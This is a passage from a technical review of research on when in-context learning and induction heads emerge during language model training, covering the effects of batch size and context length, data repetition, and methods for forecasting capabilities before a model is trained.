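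Few-shot accuracy therefore starts to improve near Olsson's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in models that differ a hundredfold in size. This is the best evidence for a fixed point in few-shot accuracy itself, but the study used only eight of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, so each onset is known only to within the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. The order in which the two kinds of head appear is still fairly certain when they are 15,000 updates apart, and Kapl and colleagues found the same order in their models. The agreement between Pythia models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all share the same batch size and context length, and Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of induction heads depends on both.

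Few-shot accuracy in the finished models depends mostly on function vector heads, yet it starts to rise 15,000 updates before those heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The simpler induction mechanism would produce the first gains, and the model would later replace it with a better one. Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores first, which then declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They admit that the conjecture doesn't explain the function vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

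Another possibility is that the early gains came only from tasks that a model can solve by copying part of the prompt, such as picking out a person's name. The test also included tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. An average over both kinds starts to rise as soon as accuracy on any one task does.

### Training with less copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the link between copying and few-shot learning in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens using Pythia's settings. For one of them, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. In "Ada Lovelace met Babbage and Ada Lovelace", the second "Lovelace" wouldn't count, so the model would gain nothing by learning to copy it. The rule removed 31.7%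 of the tokens from the loss.

The change suppressed copying but did not eliminate it. At update 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the effect came from which tokens they left out.

They then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers normally have to come from outside the prompt, with five worked examples each. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the right one, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one rose to 22.1%. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary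 model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%, because much of its apparent skill had consisted of repeating an answer from the examples.

With examples chosen this way, accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both models, although the altered one never underwent the abrupt change that accompanies induction heads. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered. This is strong evidence that few-shot learning can begin without a jump in copying. It also counts against the idea that function vector heads must begin as strong induction heads, although the altered model did develop some weak induction heads, which may have been enough. The main comparison rests on one run of each model, with two supplementary runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models that showed similar trends.

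In the same experiment, the token-loss difference jumped suddenly in the ordinary model, even with a checkpoint every 100 updates. The sudden rise disappeared when Şahin and colleagues recomputed the difference using only tokens that copying could not predict. The jump that Olsson's group discovered therefore seems to be sudden mostly because of copying, rather than learning from context in general.

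### Emergent abilities as few-shot learning

The timing of few-shot learning would matter even more if other abilities depended on it. Lu and colleagues argued in 2023, in work published in 2024, that most abilities listed as emergent are really in-context learning, helped by instruction tuning. Researchers usually test for these abilities with worked examples in the prompt, so a large model might succeed by learning from the examples without having acquired a separate ability to reason.

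To separate the two, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, with and without examples and with and without instruction tuning. According to Berti and colleagues, models without examples did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tests knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tests the grammar of sentences with made-up words, which depends on formal knowledge of language. Neither needs much reasoning. Instruction tuning generally raised scores, but Lu and colleagues concluded that it did not produce genuine reasoning. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) report that the study also found strong correlations between what a model can solve from examples and how well it handles new tasks after instruction tuning, as one would expect if both draw on the same underlying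 ability.

Berti and colleagues argue that newer models have made these findings outdated. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. Such scores make it hard to argue that language models can't reason. But they don't show where the 2023 models' abilities came from, because developers had given the newer models far more training after pretraining, including training aimed at reasoning.

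Another objection is that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it without examples. A model without instruction tuning may give the wrong kind of answer, and examples can supply the format without teaching the task. Few-shot learning also can't explain every ability on the 2022 lists, since GPT-3's two-digit addition improved greatly with model size even without examples in the prompt.

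If Lu and colleagues are right about most of the other abilities, their account would predict a common starting point only if few-shot learning began at the same time for every task.

### A separate start for each task

Niu and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else, running six tasks on the Pythia checkpoints with 1,000 prompts per task. Four tasks used random tokens, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the simplest, the model has to continue a random sequence it has already seen once. The fifth task is few-shot translation of common words, as in "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->". In the sixth, the model has to name Germany's capital after being told to imagine that Canada and Germany have swapped capitals and that Canada's is now Berlin.

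Copying appeared abruptly in the 12-billion-parameter model, which scored close to zero at every checkpoint up to update 512 and had some success at update 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens. After first declining, the log probability of the right token also jumped in that interval, so the scoring rule didn't create the jump. The researchers caution that more closely spaced checkpoints might show a more gradual rise. Copying improved on sequences of common tokens before sequences of rare ones, and the gap between them narrowed until about update 20,000, then stayed about the same.

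Translation improved later and gradually, continuing well into the run, with no rapid rise between updates 512 and 1,000. Scores on the swapped capitals fluctuated so much that it is hard to say when the ability began. A single measurement of the 1-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained normally also shows weaker results on translation. After 41.7 billion tokens, the model averaged 30.3% on four tasks about word forms and other features of language, but only 4.3% on eight translation tasks.

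Accuracy also depends on model size. With random sequences of ten tokens, the fully trained 410-million-parameter model copied correctly 99.3% of the time, the 160-million-parameter model 51.8%, and the 70-million-parameter model 4.8%. All three were trained on 300 billion tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in all three at around update 1,000. A small model can evidently have heads with the right attention pattern for almost all of training and still be poor at copying, the task those heads are supposed to perform.

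Few-shot accuracy starts to rise at a different point in training for each task, and for some tasks it never rises in a small model. In Pythia, the average over many tasks starts to rise at about 2 billion tokens, when the earliest tasks begin to improve. The timing probably varies because a model must both recognise the task from the examples and be able to do it. A model that recognises a translation task still can't answer if it hasn't learned the German for "dog". Models might learn to recognise different tasks at a similar time. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Niu and colleagues found that internal directions favouring the right answer developed on much the same schedule for all six tasks, even though accuracy did not. This is only a correlation in one model, but it fits a shared early component followed by gains that depend on the task.

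A model can also lose its few-shot ability as it trains on more tokens. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on text in a new language, such as Basque. They measured learning from examples with seven symbolic tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, whose prompts contain no natural language. The model lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 updates when the new text included no English, but kept more than 94% of it when a fifth of the text was English. Both versions ended up predicting the new language almost equally well, so the loss curve did not show the difference.

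## 2022 to 2026: what moves the point at which in-context learning appears

In Pythia models of very different sizes, average few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about 2 billion training tokens. These models all share a batch size and a context length, so testing whether that number holds elsewhere requires changing the training conditions. Researchers first varied the data, training small networks on artificial sequences instead of language models on ordinary text.

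### Clustered and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label handwritten characters. They used Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, then a ninth image for the network to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise labels in its weights or look for a matching character in the context.

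The researchers tested in-context learning with two characters the network had never seen. They showed it four examples of each and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels could not help and guessing would score 50%.

Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences were clustered, or "bursty". In these sequences, the final character and one other had each already appeared three times in the context, so the network couldn't succeed just by repeating the most common label. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped too, as did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Learning from context required both clustering and a large number of characters. Giving each character several possible labels, or more varied handwriting, strengthened it further.

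These results make sense if memorising labels competes with using the context. Memorising a label helps only when the character comes up again, which is rare when there are thousands of characters. Using the context works even for a rare character, as long as its appearances are clustered. Ordinary text has this structure. For example, an unusual surname may be absent from most articles but occur ten times in one.

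In these experiments, networks that learned well from context memorised poorly, and vice versa, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got one network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the $k$th most common character a probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, which roughly matches word frequencies in many languages, the network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, failed to learn from context on the same data.

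The transformers also failed when the data lacked the right structure. The same amount of training produced the ability on some data and not on other data, so a given number of training tokens can't be enough by itself.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a threshold that more training doesn't help a model to cross. They trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task has a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers, which turns an input $x$ into an output

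$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

A prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from one task, and the model has to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks for training, then tested the model on tasks outside that set.

A model can handle this in two ways. It can memorise the $M$ training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

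$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $S_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Or it can work out $w$ from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the tasks are straight lines through zero, and the model trained only on slopes of 1 and 3. If the examples in a prompt follow a slope of 5, the first method will settle on 3, while the second will get close to 5 once it has enough examples.

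With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they became more like the second. Their predictions on the training tasks were slightly worse than perfect memorisation would have given, but they did much better on new tasks.

The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences moved the model towards memorisation below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more updates. A model below the threshold would therefore not become good at new tasks just by training on more examples of the same ones.

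The threshold also depended on the network's size, falling to about 2,900 tasks in a smaller transformer. Adding layers or lengthening the internal vectors raised it, perhaps because this leaves more room for memorising. Stronger weight decay lowered it substantially.

When the smaller transformer was trained on 1,024 tasks or fewer, its predictions came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away again. The number of updates before they began to move away grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks almost doubled it.

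### In-context learning that fades

Networks trained on handwritten characters also lost in-context learning when researchers trained them for long enough. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of network and data as Chan's group but ran most experiments for up to 50 million updates instead of 500,000. Accuracy on new characters rose and then declined, while the network slowly got better at recalling labels from its weights.

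Chan's group had seen in-context learning fade somewhat when part of the training data was not clustered, which is unsurprising because the context did not contain the answers to those sequences. Singh and colleagues made every training sequence clustered, so the network could have solved them all using only the context, but it still stopped doing so. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

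Deeper networks did not reliably keep in-context learning for longer. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a moderate skew in their frequencies delayed it, but an extreme skew ($\alpha = 2$) stopped the ability from appearing. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented the decline throughout the training runs if the penalty wasn't too strong. Wider networks also lost less of the ability, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the network's internal vectors.

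A model that learns in context at one point in training may therefore lose the ability later. Whether this happens in large language models is much less clear. The studies by Chan's, Raventós's and Singh's groups all used small networks on artificial tasks. Singh's group did not test a language model, but when it replaced the images in its experiment with vectors from the LLaMA models' vocabularies, the ability still faded. The group suggests that the many rare words and skewed word frequencies in language may explain why nobody had reported such fading in large models.

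### The same change at 64 million and 2 billion tokens

Evidence from ordinary text came from a study of human reading. People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model assigns it a low probability. Earlier work had found that probabilities from Pythia models matched reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens and less well after that, and had proposed that the number of tokens itself mattered. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the number was a coincidence, because induction heads form in Pythia at about the same time.

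They trained two-layer models in the style of GPT-2 with various batch sizes. Changing the batch size moved the point at which induction heads formed, and in three of the four sets of reading data, the point of best match to human readers moved with it. With a batch size of 4, induction heads formed at about 64 million tokens, compared with 2 billion in Pythia. These figures are rough because each marks the first saved checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passed a threshold, but the spacing of checkpoints is far too small to explain a gap of about thirtyfold.

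The token-loss difference, the measure used to identify the original window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, can also rise far earlier in a small-batch run. One-layer models, which can't easily form induction heads, started to score lower on it than two-layer models between 32 million and 64 million tokens. In Pythia, its steepest rise came between 1 and 2 billion tokens.

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on the attention pattern that induction heads use. The heads hardly developed, and the token-loss difference stayed lower than in an ordinary model. This is further causal evidence that induction heads contribute to the difference, at least in two-layer models.

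### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues turned this observation into a formula in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$. They also analysed six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all, they based the formula on 35 models.

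To locate the emergence point, Aoyama and colleagues approximated each curve of prefix-matching scores with three straight segments, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first segment meets the second. They then fitted a power law for the number of updates $U$ before that point:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

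Since each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, the number of tokens seen by then is

$$N = U \times B \times C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, this gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}.$$

With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, the result is about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly 390 updates. This is lower than the 2 billion that Aoyama and Wilcox reported, mainly because the newer figure is for the start of the rise and theirs is for the point where the score is clearly high.

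Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer updates (a factor of $2^{-0.37}$) but about 55% more tokens (a factor of $2^{0.63}$). A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the weights, so each update achieves more, but less than twice as much. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35% and raises the number of tokens by about 30%.

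Batch size and sequence length affect the emergence point differently, even when the number of tokens per batch stays the same. The formula puts emergence at 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, and at 92 million for batches of 256 sequences with 64 tokens each, though both batches contain the same number of tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of settings, using three random seeds for each. The observed values below are averages over those seeds, and the last column is calculated from the formula fitted to all 35 models.

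| Batch size | Context length | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed | Tokens, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

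From the top row to the bottom, the number of tokens rises 20-fold and the number of updates falls 25-fold. Induction heads therefore do not emerge at a fixed number of tokens or updates. Their timing is still fairly regular, because runs with different seeds agreed closely and the formula uses only settings that developers choose before training.

In the original study, a long warm-up might have delayed the change by a similar amount in every model. These runs avoid that problem because warm-up ended after about 10 million tokens, before the heads formed in any of the six combinations.

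### How well the formula holds up

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. That overstates how much the formula explains, because both counts include the known number of tokens per update, which varies about 4,000-fold between models. For the six combinations in the table, assuming that every model needs the same number of updates would still give a correlation of about 0.98 on logarithmic scales, even though the real number of updates varies 25-fold.

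As a better test, the researchers repeatedly fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in that number, which is a good result for a formula with two variables.

Adding the parameter count to the formula did not improve the fit. Its exponent was −0.003 (p = 0.966), but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.130 to 0.125, is wide enough to include a moderate effect. A model 100 times larger could need anywhere from 45% fewer updates to 78% more. Also, every model in the fit with more than 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch size and context length.

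In the table, the power law appears to flatten at larger settings. Raising the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 should have cut the number of updates by 35%, but it cut them by only 11%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut them by 40%, but it cut them by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues expect something like this, since a larger batch stops helping once the gradient estimate behind each update is already good. If the number of updates levels off, the number of tokens will grow in proportion to the batch size, faster than the formula implies.

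The models from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* can test the formula because they were not used to fit it. They had a context length of 8,192 and used about a million tokens per update, so their batch size was about 128. For these values the formula gives 375 million tokens, but the small models in that study changed at about 1 to 3 billion. Their warm-up of 1.5 billion tokens or their long context may have caused the delay, and the two studies define the point of change differently. Even so, an error of nearly threefold or more is a reason to be cautious about applying the formula to other training setups. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all the models they trained, so their results don't show how the learning rate affects the timing.

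### A jump in continuous measures

The prefix-matching score is continuous, so its abrupt change doesn't come from all-or-nothing scoring. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much a head's output raises the score of the correct token, and where the model ranks that token among the 50,257 in its vocabulary. All three measures changed abruptly at about the same time.

Accuracy rose slightly later because it stays flat until the correct token ranks first. With a batch size of 512, the model appeared from its accuracy to have failed to learn copying, even though the correct token's average rank improved abruptly. Accuracy, a harsh metric, therefore hid a sudden change in this case, while Schaeffer and colleagues had worried that such metrics could make gradual improvement look sudden.

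Fitting the formula to accuracy instead of attention also changes the exponents for updates, to −0.59 for batch size and −0.80 for context length. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the accuracy version gives about 150 million tokens, about three times as many as the attention version.

### How much repetition a model needs

An induction head is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads after 1 billion tokens of training in models with context lengths of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. At those lengths, more than 95% of the sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens, so the models had almost no examples of copying to learn from.

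To separate repetition from context length, the researchers selected text so that between 30% and 100% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. The result about timing is less certain, because it is based on seven values and the correlation of −0.64 would be fairly strong if real.

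The researchers then generated text from the statistics of real word pairs, so they could set two properties exactly. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "Ada Lovelace met Babbage and Ada Lovelace left", two of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.25. The second "Ada" is followed by the same word as the first, but the second "Lovelace" is not, so the reliability is 0.5.

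They trained 60 models with different combinations of these properties and a context length of 64. Induction heads formed in some and not in others, with a fairly clear boundary between them, which they describe as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The minimum reliability is about 0.16 when 90% of tokens are repeats and about 0.89 when only 1% are. Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although the same share of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

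The boundary doesn't transfer directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07. According to the equation, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, yet they formed at this context length. A likely reason is that repeats are unevenly spread in real text, unlike in the artificial text, so models may learn copying from a few very repetitive passages.

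In a further experiment on fully artificial text, induction heads formed at a borderline frequency of 0.1 and reliability of 0.3 only when the data had a few very common tokens, many rare ones and groups of tokens that behaved alike. This fits what Chan's group found with skewed frequencies, though here the overall shape of the data mattered only in such borderline cases.

### When a longer context causes delay

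In one series of experiments, longer contexts had the opposite effect. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on a recall task. The model reads a list of paired symbols and then one symbol from the list, and has to give its partner. An induction head can solve this. The time before accuracy reached 5% followed

$$\text{training time} = 0.55\,V^{0.79}\,P^{2.25},$$

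where $V$ is the number of different symbols and $P$ the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait nearly five times as long. That is close to the result of Muşat and colleagues, whose simplified model gives an exponent of 2. Under the formula by Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about a third.

Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay with a simpler task in which only one token in the sequence matters. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so with $n$ tokens the relevant one gets a share of $1/n$, and the model learns little from it. Attention to the token and knowledge of what to do with it then reinforce each other, much as the parts of the induction head do in Reddy's model, so the loss drops suddenly after a plateau. The plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to

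$$\frac{n\sqrt{d}}{r},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $r$ is the number of times the relevant token appears. An induction head needs two such focused attention patterns at once, which the researchers suspect is why the exponent for the recall task is so high.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context supplies more tokens per update, contains more repeated pairs, and makes the right earlier token harder to find. In language modelling, a longer sequence provides more to learn from because the model makes a prediction at every position, but in the recall task the model is scored only on the final answer, so extra pairs mostly add distractions.

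If that is right, the first two benefits should eventually run out and the third effect should take over. They may have seen signs of this when they kept the batch size at 128 and tried context lengths up to 4,096, as induction heads seemed to form later at the largest ones. They call their explanation plausible but unproven, and say that the formula may hold only until the difficulty of retrieval starts to dominate. Their evidence is weaker for the benefit of repeated pairs than for that of more tokens per update, since extra repetition did not significantly change the timing in their experiment.

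The two groups also report different effects of repetition. In the recall task, repeating the relevant symbol within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using some queries more often across the training data made it appear up to twice as soon. Aoyama and colleagues saw a steeper rise but no clear change in when it began. These results could both be true, because a steeper curve reaches 5% accuracy sooner even if it starts to rise at the same time. Too much repetition in the recall task also taught the model to pick the most frequent answer in the context, which often worked in training but failed on test sequences without repeats.

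### Adding copying to the training text

If repetition helps induction heads develop, adding artificial repetition to ordinary training text might make few-shot learning appear sooner. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. At the start of training, they put a snippet before half of the text sequences, made of 20 random tokens followed by a copy of those tokens. They reduced this share steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size had equal training compute, with or without the snippets.

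The paper describes induction heads as emerging "earlier" in the two smaller models, meaning in earlier layers. The strongest heads sat two or three layers closer to the input than in models trained on natural text alone. At 1 billion parameters, the pattern reversed. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, so the study doesn't show whether the snippets made induction heads form after fewer tokens.

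It shows that more copying does not necessarily improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models scored about the same with or without snippets. On 19 simple tasks that models have to infer from examples, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text was clearly the best. The snippets also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 14.1 to 14.9 at 1 billion parameters.

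Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered performance on the 19 tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the one trained with forward copying, so the extra copying had not made the model depend more on these heads. They chose the heads by induction score alone, so they may also have disabled some function vector heads. Because the snippets replaced natural text, some of the poorer results may come from training on less natural text. Still, the result complements the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, in which a model trained with much less copying learned many few-shot tasks about as well as an ordinary one.

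The formula for induction heads therefore can't be used to predict the timing of gains in few-shot accuracy, which Aoyama and colleagues did not measure. For Pythia, it predicts that induction heads start to form at about 0.8 billion tokens, but function vector heads appear at around 34 billion, and performance on some few-shot tasks improves until the end of training. It is also not known whether changing the batch size would shift those later gains in the same way. The largest model used to derive the formula has 6.9 billion parameters, so applying it to frontier models, which are far larger, is still an extrapolation.

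## 2023 to 2026: predicting abilities before a model is trained

The most direct way to test whether abilities are predictable is to forecast a large model's performance from measurements of small models, then train the large model and check the forecast. This is a harder test than rescoring old results, because someone who has already seen the results can often find a metric that makes the curve smooth. An accurate forecast also gives developers time to prepare for a dangerous ability.

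### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two successful forecasts. For the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where $C$ is compute and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was accurate.

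The second forecast was for HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls roughly as a power law,

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where the average is over a set of problems $P$. As with Schaeffer's formula for exact match, taking the logarithm undoes the effect of having to get a whole answer right. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

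This shows that an ability can be predictable across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only if every small model in the fit solves each problem at least once in a large number of attempts. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only for abilities that small models already have to a slight degree. It also predicts a geometric mean, which can differ a lot from the ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%. Outsiders can't repeat the prediction, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data.

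OpenAI also gives the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and asks whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one, even if the person wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in the worked examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. These examples fit both the correct rule, judging the bet by its odds, and the wrong rule, judging it by its outcome. In the test question, a good bet lost or a bad one won.

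Performance on this task had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

### Counting very rare successes

If small models succeed once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test gives them a score of zero and leaves nothing to extrapolate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by sampling far more answers. They kept the strict scoring rule, on the grounds that a gentler metric tells you little about the score people actually care about. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

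1. Sample an answer from the model at random and check whether it is right.
2. Repeat until the model has succeeded $r$ times, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2, or has made about 100,000 attempts.
3. Estimate the success rate as $\text{PU} = r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts.

A model that first succeeds on attempt 40,000 gets an estimated success rate of 0.0025%. The estimates are noisy, and with $r = 1$ they are also too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000. This relative bias shrinks as the success rate rises, so it inflates the estimates for the smallest models most.

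By the same reasoning as in Schaeffer's formula for exact match, the success rate of a model with $N$ parameters should be about

$$\text{PU} \approx \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha}).$$

A plot of $\log(-\log \text{PU})$ against $\log N$ is then a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models. For example, suppose that making a model four times larger raises its success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of the rate falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Making the model four times larger again should reduce this value by another quarter, to 5.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.56%.

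Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest. One forecast extrapolated the average success rate across all problems, and the other fitted a separate curve to each problem, using the loss on the correct answer where successes were too rare.

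| Test | Training text | Actual success rate (%) | Forecast from the average (%) | Forecast problem by problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Working out dates | Mixture | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Naming a film from emoji | Mixture | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The 0.05% error that the paper highlights is for the first row and is the smallest of the four. The problem-by-problem forecast for the emoji task, which others had cited as an emergent ability, was 19% too high. That forecast is still useful, because a conventional test would have given every small model a score of zero on the task. However, the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute, so the paper extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did.

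The method was less successful on tasks designed to test few-shot learning. Hu and colleagues used eight BIG-Bench tasks whose worked examples follow patterns unlike those in ordinary text. On five of them, the line bent toward faster improvement, which the researchers call "accelerated emergence", so a straight line through the small models' results would have underestimated the larger models. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to show whether the line bent. The exact shapes are uncertain because each task had only 20 questions, but the result suggests that few-shot learning may be harder to forecast than coding.

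Hu and colleagues also proved that multi-step reasoning can't explain this bend. If each step follows the scaling law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually limits the model's performance, so improvement slows instead of speeding up. They suggest instead that a model may have two circuits for the same task, and that the one that improves faster takes over once the model is large enough. A curve based on two circuits fit the data better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they describe their check as superficial. If they are right, studying small models may provide very little information about the circuit that will matter in larger ones.

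PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where a model with no ability scores 25% on four options and this hides any small improvement.

### Bringing the emergence point forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities on which all the available models still score at chance. They used finetuning, which is further training of a finished model or checkpoint on examples of one task. Finetuned models start to do better than chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. With more finetuning data, it appears in even weaker models.

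The method treats a few-shot prompt as the limiting case of a very small finetuning set:

1. Take checkpoints from one model's training run, all of which score near chance when prompted.
2. Finetune each on various amounts of task data and measure its accuracy.
3. Fit a curve that stays flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to an emergence point $E$, then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

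4. Reduce $D$, the number of finetuning examples, to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, and read off $E$.

The first equation has much the same form as the loss threshold that Du's group proposed. Snell and colleagues fitted it using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They then checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 nats of the actual one.

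To see how early they could have made each forecast, they removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit. On MMLU, they could predict emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for the maths word problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

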